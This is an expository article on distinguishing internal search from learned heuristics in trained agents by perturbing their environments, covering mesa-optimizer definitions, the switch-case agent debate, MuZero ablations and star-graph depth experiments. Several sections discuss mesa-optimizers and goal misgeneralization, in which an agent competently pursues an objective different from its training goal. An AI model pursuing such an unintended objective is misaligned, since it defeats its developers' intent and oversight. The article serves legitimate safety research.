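# Telling Internal Search from Heuristics by Changing an Agent's Environment

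## Search and heuristics as accounts of a trained network

A neural network trained to win games, solve puzzles or find its way through a building may choose its actions by search, comparing possible courses of action internally and taking the one with the best predicted outcome. Or it may use heuristics, learned rules that lead straight from the present situation to a good action. Training rewards good results regardless of the method, so a network's success alone does not show which one it uses. To find out, researchers examine the network's inner workings, or they deliberately change its environment (a perturbation) and watch how its behavior responds. The difference matters for AI safety because an agent that searches and an agent that follows rules may behave alike in training but differently in situations that training never covered.

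### One maze agent, two programs

Consider an agent that finds its way out of mazes. Each maze has narrow corridors and a single exit, and every wall connects to the outer wall, so no corridor loops back on itself. The agent starts in a random cell with a full view of the maze and always gets out.

One program that would produce this behavior starts by listing the cells next to the agent. It extends each of these one-step routes a cell at a time, dropping any that hit a dead end, until one reaches the exit. The agent then takes the first step of that route. Another program contains no routes, only four rules about nearby walls. If there is an opening on the right, the agent turns right and steps through it. Otherwise, it goes straight if the way ahead is open, turns left if only the left is open, and turns around if nothing is open. This is the familiar method of keeping one hand on the wall,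 which always leads to the exit in mazes of this kind.

Someone who recorded only whether the agent got out could not tell the programs apart. A record of every step would help, since the wall-follower walks into dead ends and out again, but this clue is unreliable. If the corridors leading to dead ends happened to have narrow entrances in all the training mazes, a network could learn a fifth rule, never to turn from a junction into a corridor with a narrow entrance. It would then walk nearly the same routes as the search program.

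Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing based on that evaluation. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the situation to an action or a value without comparing possible futures. A plan is a sequence of future actions that the agent represents. An agent can have a plan without having searched, as when a delivery robot replays a memorized route without comparing alternatives. Look-ahead means computing future moves or states and using them to choose the present action. It is not search if the agent follows only one possible future.

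Two quantities describe how hard a problem is for a searching agent. Depth is the number of steps ahead the agent must consider to choose the right action now, and the branching factor is the number of options at each step. The computation needed for exhaustive search grows exponentially with depth. With three options at each junction, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences of turns through ten junctions and about 3.5 billion through twenty. A rule about nearby walls requires the same amount of computation at every step, however large the maze.

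*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, lists four things any search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the states each action can lead to, a heuristic that determines which states to expand, and a value function that picks the final plan. The wall-follower has only a crude version of the first, a representation of the walls around it. Researchers disagree about whether the Sokoban network itself searches.

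### Optimizers defined by structure and by outcome

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Much of the debate in AI safety starts from this definition. A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. In the paper's terms, a trained network that also runs its own search is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is not guaranteed to match the objective used in training.

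Under this definition, a system's behavior does not determine whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm. The cap's designer did the searching. Of the two maze programs, only the one that extends and discards routes is an optimizer.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system differently, as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even if someone nudges it. A tree also qualifies, since it keeps growing after it loses a branch. Billiard balls on a table do not, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap fails this definition too, because water that has got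 outside does not tend to go back in.

The maze agent meets Flint's definition whether it runs the search program or the wall-follower. The target is the agent standing at the exit, and the basin of attraction includes every cell of the maze. If someone moves the agent to another corridor halfway through, the search program will build new routes from there, the wall-follower will keep applying its four rules, and either program will still reach the exit.

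Flint does name one property on which the programs differ, retargetability. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a new target and leave it just as robust. If the search program stores the exit's coordinates in memory, overwriting them reliably sends the agent to another cell. The wall-follower stores no coordinates to overwrite. But this test requires opening up the agent and editing it, so it again depends on internal structure.

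Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a related distinction. A selection process can produce any candidate, get feedback on its quality and try again, and only its final output counts. A control process, such as a thermostat, gets one path through the world, and every action along it counts. The categories overlap, because a chess program has to play each actual game well and does so by running a selection process internally. Demski also notes that a guided missile could track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course by formula, without searching. A model of the world is therefore weak evidence of search. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* separates trying options out in the world from trying them out in an internal model. By that standard, the wall-follower does search the world in a sense, because it enters a dead end, finds nothing and comes back, but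 it never predicts the dead end and chooses accordingly.

### The switch-case agent

Matthew Barnett thought the internal-search definition was too narrow. Humans, whom evolution produced with goals of their own, are supposed to be the prime example of mesa-optimizers. But *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* points out that most of their optimizing is implicit, so the definition seems to exclude humans. Barnett then described an agent that could competently pursue the wrong goal without any search. It repeatedly classifies the state of the world and performs the action sequence assigned to that state. It is called a "switch-case agent" after the switch statement, the programming construct that works this way.

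His example is a simulated lunar lander. During training the landing pad is always red, though the pair of flags around it is what makes it a landing pad. The network might learn something like this: if red ground lies to the left, fire the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if it lies to the right, reverse the figures; if it lies directly below, fire both at 35%. If this lander is then placed above a blue pad and a red crater, it will steer skillfully into the crater without ever comparing trajectories.

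Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied that this looked to him like optimization whose objective depends on a switch statement. He argued that an objective can have several parts, and that interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal activity) should work here because a switch statement is easy to read once someone has found it. He also thought, though he was unsure, that capabilities robust enough to be dangerous probably need real optimization somewhere. He was more worried about a case in which the agent's own optimization keeps changing the switch.

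Barnett answered that one can always rationalize an objective for any agent, and that the useful question is which description helps to prevent failures. For example, it is true but uninformative that a calculator maximizes the probability of printing whatever its source code makes it print. Barnett seems to have the stronger argument about the simple lander, because the 2019 paper itself notes that even a brick has the trivial objective of doing what it in fact does. Hubinger's reading fits a richer version of the agent, which Barnett also described, whose rules call on powerful subroutines such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. That version does contain search, and the dispute is about whether to blame failures on the search or on the rule that launched it.

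The distinction between search and heuristics matters for predicting how an agent will behave in a new environment. Hubinger and his co-authors imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and then moved to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It may go for the red objects. If it searches, the criterion it selects by "has become an objective of sorts", as Hubinger put it on the podcast AXRP (2021), and it should find good routes to red things even in mazes quite unlike the old ones. If it follows rules, it should lose its competence where the rules no longer work, although the lander shows that rules can work in enough new situations to do harm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) therefore studies the pursuit of unintended goals without assuming that the network searches.

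### Cases in between

Few practical systems use only search or only heuristics. Nearly every search that has to finish in reasonable time relies on heuristics. *Learning to Play* (2026), on reinforcement learning in games, describes their use in evaluation functions, which score positions, and in move generation, which leaves out unpromising moves. Heuristics let a search expand the most promising branches first instead of enumerating everything. The 1997 match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov marked the success of this approach.

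In a maze, the obvious heuristic is the straight-line distance to the exit. The algorithm A* adds this estimate to the distance already covered and extends the partial route with the lowest total. The better the estimate, the fewer wrong corridors it explores, and with a perfect estimate it would go directly to the exit. In the discussion under the post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov accepted that search is therefore a matter of degree. An infinitely efficient search never considers a worse option, so it no longer searches.

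A network can also learn to reproduce the results of a search without searching itself. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes policy networks that learn to match the moves that occur during a heuristic search. Once trained, these networks sample actions directly. Similarly, the game-playing system AlphaZero has a policy network that learns to imitate the choices of a tree search that programmers wrote by hand. Vendrov guessed that this network does not search on its own, but said it might fail in new situations in some of the same ways as a system that does. A large enough table of situations and moves could copy a search even more closely.

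Rules can call a search, as in Barnett's richer agent. A search can also depend on rules, because an efficient search has to select what to evaluate next at each step, and there is usually no time to search for the best choice. How much an agent relies on each may also vary with the situation. A chess program can play its opening moves from memory and start searching once the position is unfamiliar. A maze agent might follow walls along corridors and compare routes only at junctions. Asking whether such an agent searches, without specifying when, can therefore lead to a wrong answer. An experimenter who tested the chess program only on well-known openings would wrongly conclude that it doesn't search.

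The candidates in a search need not be whole plans. John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) gives the example of a trip to the grocery store in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. People first find a gap in the calendar, because time is scarce, and then pick a nearby store, because stores are plentiful, rather than listing complete trips and ranking them. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) suggests that a chess player may search over threats that any good plan has to deal with before looking at particular moves. These processes count as search so long as the agent evaluates alternatives, but the alternatives are partial plans or constraints, so an investigator who looks inside a network for complete sequences of moves could miss them.

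### What counts as internal

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, through a fixed series of layers, with no written intermediate reasoning. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a set of numbers it carries from one step to the next, so a single computation can span several passes. Experimenters sometimes give such a network thinking steps, which are extra rounds of this internal computation before it must act.

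A language model can also write down three options, discuss each and pick one. That may well be search, but it happens in readable text outside the network and raises different questions. The tree search that programmers wrapped around AlphaZero's network is also outside the network. The distinction between search inside and outside the network matters most for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Within one forward pass of a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits the number of consecutive steps, as NicholasKees and janus stress. Writing text allows more steps, because each new word becomes input to another pass. A model might therefore search over a page of text while producing every word by heuristics.

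### Whether training favors search

The first argument for expecting search is based on compression. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training methods tend to favor simple solutions, and that a search can be a very short description of a very complicated policy. For example, if a network is trained on a single long, twisted maze, specifying every turn takes much more information than specifying a general procedure for solving mazes. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training on that one maze could produce a network that solves all mazes.

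Variety in the environment should push the same way, and here they offered a small model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining possibilities in half. Training supplies P bits in total. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The network's own search contributes x bits in whichever situation it faces, and building a search of that strength uses up f(x) of the training budget. What remains goes into tuning rules, spread over all N situations. If training picks the x that gives the most optimization in each situation, then

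x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], with f(x) no larger than P.

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and tuned rules supply 997.5 of the 1,002.5 bits in each situation. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and the rules supply 75 of 125 bits. With 1,000 situations, the whole budget should go into search, which then provides 100 bits in each situation, compared with 10 from rules alone.

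The paper calls this a toy model, and its conclusion depends on assuming that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. That assumption fails badly for the wall-follower, whose four rules handle endlessly many mazes and take no longer to describe than the search program.

Vendrov disputes the compression argument itself. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarcer than the computer's. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, instead adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov suggests limits of 50 consecutive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Within such limits, any computation a search uses to evaluate bad candidates is unavailable for running better rules. Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this, expecting a penalty on running time to favor heuristics that training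 works out in advance. The compression advantage also shrinks in transformers, because their layers do not share weights. A network that evaluates candidates at several points in one forward pass has to learn the evaluation separately at each point, and NicholasKees and janus note that the search then no longer has a short description.

Wentworth replied within days that people who find search wasteful are picturing the wrong kind of search, in which a program generates whole plans and discards most of them. Efficient search relies on heuristics, which general methods can produce. One method is to drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, an estimate that works for any start and any exit. Search is also recursive. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle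 can include planning a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. This favors a single procedure that accepts any goal over many procedures with fixed goals.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called the point about heuristics a strong argument and said he now thought it substantially more likely that networks would learn something like A*. He said the point about recursion applied only to recurrent networks. He still rejected the compression argument, arguing that gradient descent, with the usual penalty on large parameters, favors small parameter values rather than short descriptions. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some mathematics hinting that these two preferences might nearly coincide, and Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux for him.

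Part of the disagreement is over what counts as search. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Vendrov reserved the word for processes that evaluate a number of candidates, a definition that includes A* but excludes methods like Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a system of equations directly. Agreeing on a definition would still leave the factual question of what gradient descent finds. The arguments on that question rest on general considerations about programs and training, with hardly any measurements of trained networks, and they do not establish how likely a particular network is to use search. They are more useful for predicting where search is likely to appear. Vendrov made an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where rules offer no shortcut and search has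 little or no disadvantage. Hubinger and colleagues thought search more likely in networks that can store intermediate results and return to them, as recurrent networks do.

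## When a changed environment can tell the accounts apart

Suppose an experimenter moves the maze agent into mazes twice as large as any it trained in, and it starts getting lost. It might be searching and running out of computation, or following rules that don't fit the larger mazes. If it still finds the exit, that fits both the search program and the wall-follower. Before a search account can predict anything, researchers have to specify the algorithm, its computation budget, and how accurate its model of the maze is. For a heuristic account, they have to specify the rules and the situations they cover.

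### Two specific accounts

Suppose the search system has a correct map, and at every junction it compares up to 60,000 sequences of turns and takes the shortest one that leads outside. It can then look ten junctions ahead when each junction has three options, fifteen when each has two, and only seven when each has four. This account therefore predicts where failures should begin and how that point should move as the number of options per junction changes.

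The heuristic system recognizes the arrangement of the next two junctions. It has memorized the correct turn for every arrangement that was common in training, and it guesses for the others. Every exit in training had a green frame, so its rules also favor turns toward green. Depth and branching affect this system only when they introduce arrangements that were not in its training.

| Change to the mazes | This search system | This heuristic system | Searchers that escape the prediction | Heuristic systems that escape the prediction |
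|---|---|---|---|---|
| More depth or more branches | Succeeds up to 15, 10 or 7 junctions (with 2, 3 or 4 options), then often fails | Success follows the share of familiar arrangements, whatever the depth | A* with a good distance estimate gets much further; a searcher with a tiny budget fails early | The wall-follower succeeds at any depth |
| Familiar corridors in new combinations | Does as well as on old combinations of equal depth | Guesses wherever the right turn depends on a new combination | One whose learned value estimates fit only the old combinations | One whose rules use local features that stay reliable |
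| A green frame around a dead end | Ignores the frame | Heads for the frame | One that searches for green and takes a good route to the wrong place | One that met green dead ends in training |

The variants that escape the test are ordinary systems, so an experimenter can't dismiss them as far-fetched. Better test problems can rule some of them out. Star-shaped graphs let experimenters set depth and branching exactly, and puzzles whose subgoals interfere leave less room for local rules. Checking the agent's route to a distractor also helps show whether the agent has the wrong goal or isn't searching.

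### Fourteen problems out of twenty

Suppose the search account predicts that an agent will solve 80% of a set of new problems, and a narrow heuristic account predicts 30%. The agent solves 14 of 20. If the problems are independent, the probability of exactly 14 successes at success rate p is C(20,14) × p^14 × (1 − p)^6, where C(20,14) is the number of ways to pick 14 problems out of 20. That comes to 10.9% under the search account and 0.02% under the heuristic account. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favors search:

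(0.8 / 0.3)^14 × (0.2 / 0.7)^6 ≈ 500.

An experimenter who had thought the heuristic account ten times as likely as search should now favor search by 50 to 1.

Then a critic points out that training covered more than the experimenter assumed, and that rules with this coverage should solve 70% of the new problems. The ratio becomes

(0.8 / 0.7)^14 × (0.2 / 0.3)^6 ≈ 0.57,

which is slightly against search, although the agent did nothing different. Someone who cannot tell which heuristic account is right, and gives the two equal weight, gets a ratio of about 1.1, which is hardly evidence at all.

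Running more problems helps, but slowly. If the agent solves 80% of such problems, about 12 are enough on average to reach 500 to 1 against the 30% account, but reaching the same ratio against the 70% account takes about 240. Looking for problems on which even broad rules should fail is usually more efficient. Experimenters also need to fix both predictions before the test, because the search account is just as easy to adjust. Assuming a smaller search budget, for example, might lower its prediction to 70% too.

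### What a falling success curve leaves open

The most common result in tests of this kind is that success falls as problems get longer. A searcher that makes a fatal error on 5% of its steps, perhaps because it misreads a wall, completes about 60% of ten-step problems (0.95^10) and about 36% of twenty-step problems (0.95^20). A system that has memorized patterns covering the same percentages of problems, and solves exactly the problems they cover, would have the same success rates, so these rates alone can't distinguish the two systems.

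Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that AI agents' results on research-engineering tasks fit a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The half-life of the searcher above is about 13.5 steps. Ord later concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve of success rate against task length cannot support this conclusion. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same curve, because most successes on long tasks are on the easier ones.

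Running each problem twice helps distinguish the error-prone searcher from the system with memorized patterns. The searcher solves any ten-step problem about 60% of the time, so it succeeds on both runs in about 36% of cases. The system with memorized patterns solves the same problems each time, so it succeeds on both runs in 60% of cases. Zhao uses this agreement between runs to separate occasional failure on the same task from differences between tasks. Agreement between runs does not separate search from heuristics, though, because a searcher with a fixed budget and no random errors also solves some problems every time and others never.

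A longer task doesn't necessarily require deeper look-ahead, either. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, contrast a hundred independent renames in a code base with a database change that has fewer stages, each building on the last. Only the second kind of task can require much look-ahead. They say success may fall with length because ordinary errors accumulate, because long tasks contain harder steps, or because earlier work makes later steps harder. They propose measuring success on each stage separately, multiplying the results, and comparing the product with success on the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs with probability 0.8 should finish all four about 41% of the time. If it finishes only 10% of the time, its failure rate on the separate repairs doesn't fully explain the result.

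*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports such a gap for the language model Qwen3 30B. The model solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of those. The paper attributes the gap to errors that are correlated across steps. That explanation looks incomplete because, at a given average error rate, errors that cluster in a few runs leave more runs free of them, which would raise success on long tasks. Another of the paper's results suggests that long tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones. A limit on how far ahead the model can look would not obviously cause this increase in early failures.

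### Varying depth and familiarity separately

Experimenters often make problems deeper and less familiar at the same time, because the deepest problems are usually absent from training. The search and heuristic accounts then both predict failure. A crossed design varies depth and familiarity independently. For the maze agent, experimenters could use mazes of eight and fourteen junctions, with three options at each junction, and build some mazes of each size from arrangements common in training and others from arrangements absent from it.

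The search system should solve both familiar and unfamiliar eight-junction mazes and often fail at fourteen junctions, even when every arrangement is familiar. The heuristic system should solve familiar mazes of both sizes and do badly on unfamiliar ones of both sizes. If depth and familiarity both matter, the agent may combine the two methods, for example by searching with value estimates learned from familiar mazes. Comparing only short familiar mazes with long unfamiliar ones would not distinguish these three cases, because success would fall in all of them.

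Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, show how large the resulting mistake can be. They trained small AlphaZero-style agents to play Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. A hand-written module, which steered the agents' tree search toward moves that answer an immediate threat, was switched on or off independently in training and testing. In Gomoku, agents that never had the module answered 13.8% of threats, and agents that always had it answered all of them. From that comparison alone, training appears to have added 86 percentage points. But agents that trained with the module and played without it answered only 26.3%, so training accounted for about 13 of those points.

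The benefit of training with the module also depended on whether the threats were familiar. In one Gomoku run with the module off at test time, agents trained with it beat agents trained without it by 17.3 points on familiar kinds of threat and by 1.3 points on new kinds. With the module on, they answered 1,461 of 1,500 new kinds of threat. The module is only a set of pattern rules, so good play in unfamiliar positions can come from rules that are general enough. All these agents ran a short tree search in every condition, and the crossed design separated the module's direct help from what the network had learned.

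### Other reasons for failure or success

An agent may fail on a new problem because the problem looks unfamiliar. The control is to change the appearance and keep the structure the same. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, did this by replacing every name in 360 planning tasks with a random string. Classical planners, which are hand-written search programs, don't use the meaning of names, so their results stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 solved tasks to 231, GPT-5 from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. An experimenter who had changed names and structure together could have mistaken these losses for an inability to plan. The losses also don't show that the models lack search, because a searcher has to understand a problem before it can search. These models reason in writing before they answer, so the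 results provide little evidence about search inside a forward pass.

Training coverage is harder to control. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks for the experiment, which prevents a model from recalling exact solutions. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized the type of puzzle despite the random names. It did so for four of the eight types, including Sokoban, and never for the other four. After the renaming, it solved a net seven fewer tasks in each group, so recognition does not explain how well it held up. But rules learned in training can still solve a newly generated task. A stricter control leaves whole kinds of structure out of training, as Li and colleagues did with their new threats.

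Larger problems can also exceed a network's capacity to store past observations. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent networks to find food and water and avoid predators in a large simulated landscape. In new arenas, the agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food, which looks like planning. Reducing the recurrent part of the network from 512 units to 64 impaired performance. Removing a training exercise in which the network predicted its own position also impaired performance, but only in large arenas, apparently because the agent lost track of where it was. Someone who saw only the worse results in large arenas might have blamed limited look-ahead.

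The usual control for capacity is to repeat the test with networks of several sizes, but a larger network may also be able to search further. It helps to add problems that are large but shallow, such as a big maze with long corridors and few choices. If the agent fails on these too, search depth is not the cause.

Deeper problems often take longer to describe, and a longer input can lower accuracy even when the problem is no deeper. In four experiments on two open language models, Zhao asked for a chain of steps and then for one twice as long. Accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for most of the drop on one model and about half on the other. The remedy is to pad the easy problems until they are as long as the hard ones. In a maze, the padding could be sealed rooms.

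The remaining confound is that test problems may contain a shortcut, which makes an agent look better than it is. In the mazes of the previous section, for example, narrow entrances mark dead ends. Experimenters can run simple rule-following agents on the test and discard any problems those agents solve, or change the problems so that the shortcut stops working.

Psychologists met this difficulty in the two-step task, a test for planning in people and animals. In a simplified version, option A usually leads to room a and option B to room b, but each sometimes leads to the other room. One room has rewards more often, and the better room changes from time to time. Suppose a subject picks A, lands in b by chance and finds a reward. A planner should now switch to B, because B usually leads to b, whereas a subject that just repeats rewarded choices should stay with A. But a subject following a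 fixed rule, to pick A after a reward in a and B after a reward in b, would also switch, without predicting where either option leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version that separates this rule from planning by occasionally reversing which room each option usually leads to. After a reversal, the fixed rule usually sends the subject to the wrong room, while a planner can learn the new connections and use them.

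### Calibration on systems with a known mechanism

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had exposed the loophole by simulating agents they had programmed. The standard analysis of the simplified task made even a simpler agent, which only repeated rewarded choices, appear to plan. This happened because the agent's choices before a trial affected which outcomes it was likely to see, and the analysis counted that effect as knowledge of the rooms. A corrected analysis removed the error for that agent but still classified the fixed rule as planning. Fitting a model of each agent to the full record of choices did distinguish the agents.

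Experimenters can calibrate a test by giving it to systems whose mechanism they know before using it on one whose mechanism is unknown. The pass rates can replace guesses in a likelihood ratio. If 90% of known searchers and 60% of known rule-followers pass, a pass favors search by only 1.5 to 1. The known systems have to resemble the unknown one, so a hand-written planner with a perfect map is a poor stand-in for a network that learned an imperfect model.

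MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, is a closer match. It learns a model of its game and runs a programmed tree search inside that model. Because the search is a separate program, researchers can switch it off. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did this on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robots. They scored each variant from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the full system.

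| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Only one step of look-ahead in training, no search in the test | 46.7% |
| Search to compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Search to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but no search in the test | 90.3% |
| Search in training and in the test | 100% |

In a separate comparison, switching off search at test time lowered the performance of fully trained agents by 7.4 percentage points. Most of the benefit of search had come during training, when the network learned to imitate the moves that search recommended. So on familiar tasks, an agent that searches can behave much like one that relies only on what it learned from search. But search at test time mattered a good deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

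Search also brought only small gains in new environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. More search raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulated continuations per move, after which scores dropped sharply as errors in the learned model built up. Replacing that model with a perfect simulator helped more, but scores leveled off far below those of agents trained on the new mazes. Agents with the same network can also behave very differently depending on how they search. When the researchers replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. Breadth-first search tries moves that the trained network would rarely make, and the network's value estimates for those moves were unreliable.

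*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that search improved play substantially throughout training on three other tasks, so its effect on familiar tasks is not always small. The paper also found that MuZero's model was most accurate for actions the agent was already likely to take, and less accurate the less likely the action. When a changed environment calls for unusual actions, the search therefore has to rely on the model's least accurate predictions, which helps to explain the finding about new mazes. Failure after such a change is weak evidence that an agent does not search.

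Some agents that plan with a model fail tests designed to detect planning. One such test has two goals, worth 4 and 2 points. After the agent has learned to prefer the first goal, that goal's value drops to 1, and the agent gets new experience only near it. An agent that uses its model well should now head for the second goal from everywhere else. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced this test and found that MuZero did much better than a standard model-free method but still fell well short of ideal behavior. The test is deliberately narrow, and *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes it as a measure of one ability, applying new information in places the agent has not recently visited.

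Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, ran an improved version of the test on three simple agents in a grid. All three planned with a learned model and did equally well before the change, but only one switched goals. That agent used its model to update the values of randomly chosen places. The second updated only the value of the place where it stood, so it never revised its values for the rest of the grid. The third had learned to predict two steps ahead on the assumption that it would keep acting as before. These two mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing. An agent with no model kept walking to the old goal and collected its 1 point, so it outscored two agents that planned, and a higher score was not a reliable sign of planning.

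## Graph problems made deeper and wider

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. Finding a route through a graph is one of the simplest problems that can require look-ahead. Before using such problems as tests, experimenters need to know how much harder a deeper or wider graph should be for an agent that searches.

### Three cost curves

A tree with three options at each step and a target six steps from the start has 3^6, or 729, leaves, which are the nodes at the tips of its branches. A program that explores one route at a time from the start may have to visit all of them. A program that begins at the target and repeatedly looks up which node leads to the current one needs only six steps. A third program merges paths in parallel. It starts with the edges, which are paths of one step, and in each round joins paths that meet end to end. Its paths can be up to two steps long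 after one round, four after two and eight after three, so it has a path to the target after three rounds.

| Program | 3 options, 6 steps | 6 options, 6 steps | 3 options, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route at a time from the start | Up to 729 leaves | Up to 46,656 leaves | Up to 531,441 leaves |
| Back from the target | 6 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
| Merging paths in parallel | 3 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |

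Merging still takes a lot of work in total, but each transformer layer processes all parts of the input simultaneously, so the model can do much of that work at once and needs consecutive layers only for the rounds.

Knowing that an agent searches therefore doesn't tell us how quickly its computation will grow as the graph gets deeper or wider. If the agent explores one route at a time, its success should collapse as the options multiply, so sustained success counts against that program but not against the other two. Many more programs are possible. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers in the Dark* that transformers can represent several strategies for exploring an unknown tree, from picking unexplored nodes at random to favoring branches that have given good results so far.

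### Star graphs, one depth at a time

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, introduced a task that removes most local clues. In a star graph, k branches leave a central node, and each branch is a chain of m nodes. The network has to get from the center to a target at the end of one branch. All branches look alike from the center, so no rule about nearby nodes can pick the right one.

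Their transformers were trained to produce the route one node at a time, and they failed. During training, the network is given the correct route up to each point, so it can predict every node after the first by following a single edge, and only the first node requires look-ahead.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked for the first node alone, with no written reasoning. They numbered the nodes at random, shuffled the list of edges, and kept all test graphs out of training. A network that names one of the center's neighbors at random is right 1/k of the time, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

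skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The researchers counted a model as succeeding at a given depth if it beat chance, at a significance level of 10^−5, for at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10).

They excluded m = 2 because the answer is then the target's only neighbor, which a network can find by looking up one edge. At m = 3 it has to look up two edges in succession, and in general it has to look up m − 1.

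Each training run used one depth and one branch count. If a model succeeded at three steps, the researchers went back to the original model and trained it on four-step graphs, and so on, so no model could learn short problems first and then extend its method. The models received feedback only on the final answer. The table shows at how many of the five branch counts each model learned to beat chance.

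| Model | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Every success in the table had a skill of at least 0.96, and nearly every failure was close to 0. Oddly, at five steps, Qwen3-32B learned graphs with four and five branches but not those with two or three, and GPT-4o learned graphs with ten branches but not those with four. Near the limit, whether a model learns the strategy in a given training run seems to depend partly on luck.

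The models also had very different amounts of training data. The small transformer, which started from scratch, was trained on 100,000 graphs, the Qwen models on 2,000 or 10,000, and GPT-4o on only 100. The two-step gap between the small transformer and GPT-4o is therefore a poor measure of the effect of scale. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise GPT-4o's limit.

The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, from March 2026. With its reasoning switched off, it solved problems of up to five steps without examples and up to seven with three solved examples in the prompt. With the examples, its average score declined gradually, from 0.82 at five steps to 0.63 at six, and at eight steps it did no better than chance.

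### Different failures from breadth and depth

Training usually had two stages. First the network learned to name any neighbor of the center, which raised its accuracy to 1/k. Then it either suddenly learned the whole strategy or started memorizing the training graphs, which did not help with new ones.

Extra branches and extra steps caused failures at different stages. With ten branches, the small transformer did not learn to name a neighbor reliably, and its skill stayed slightly below 0. With four steps and fewer branches, it generally learned to name neighbors but did not learn which one was right. The larger models handled ten branches easily at depths they could learn, so only depth was a problem for them.

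GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six steps, which have 13 nodes, but solved graphs with ten branches of three steps, which have 31. Graph size therefore does not explain why deeper problems are harder, which addresses the worry that they are harder only because they take longer to describe. The result is also evidence against the model exploring one branch at a time, since that should be much slower with ten branches.

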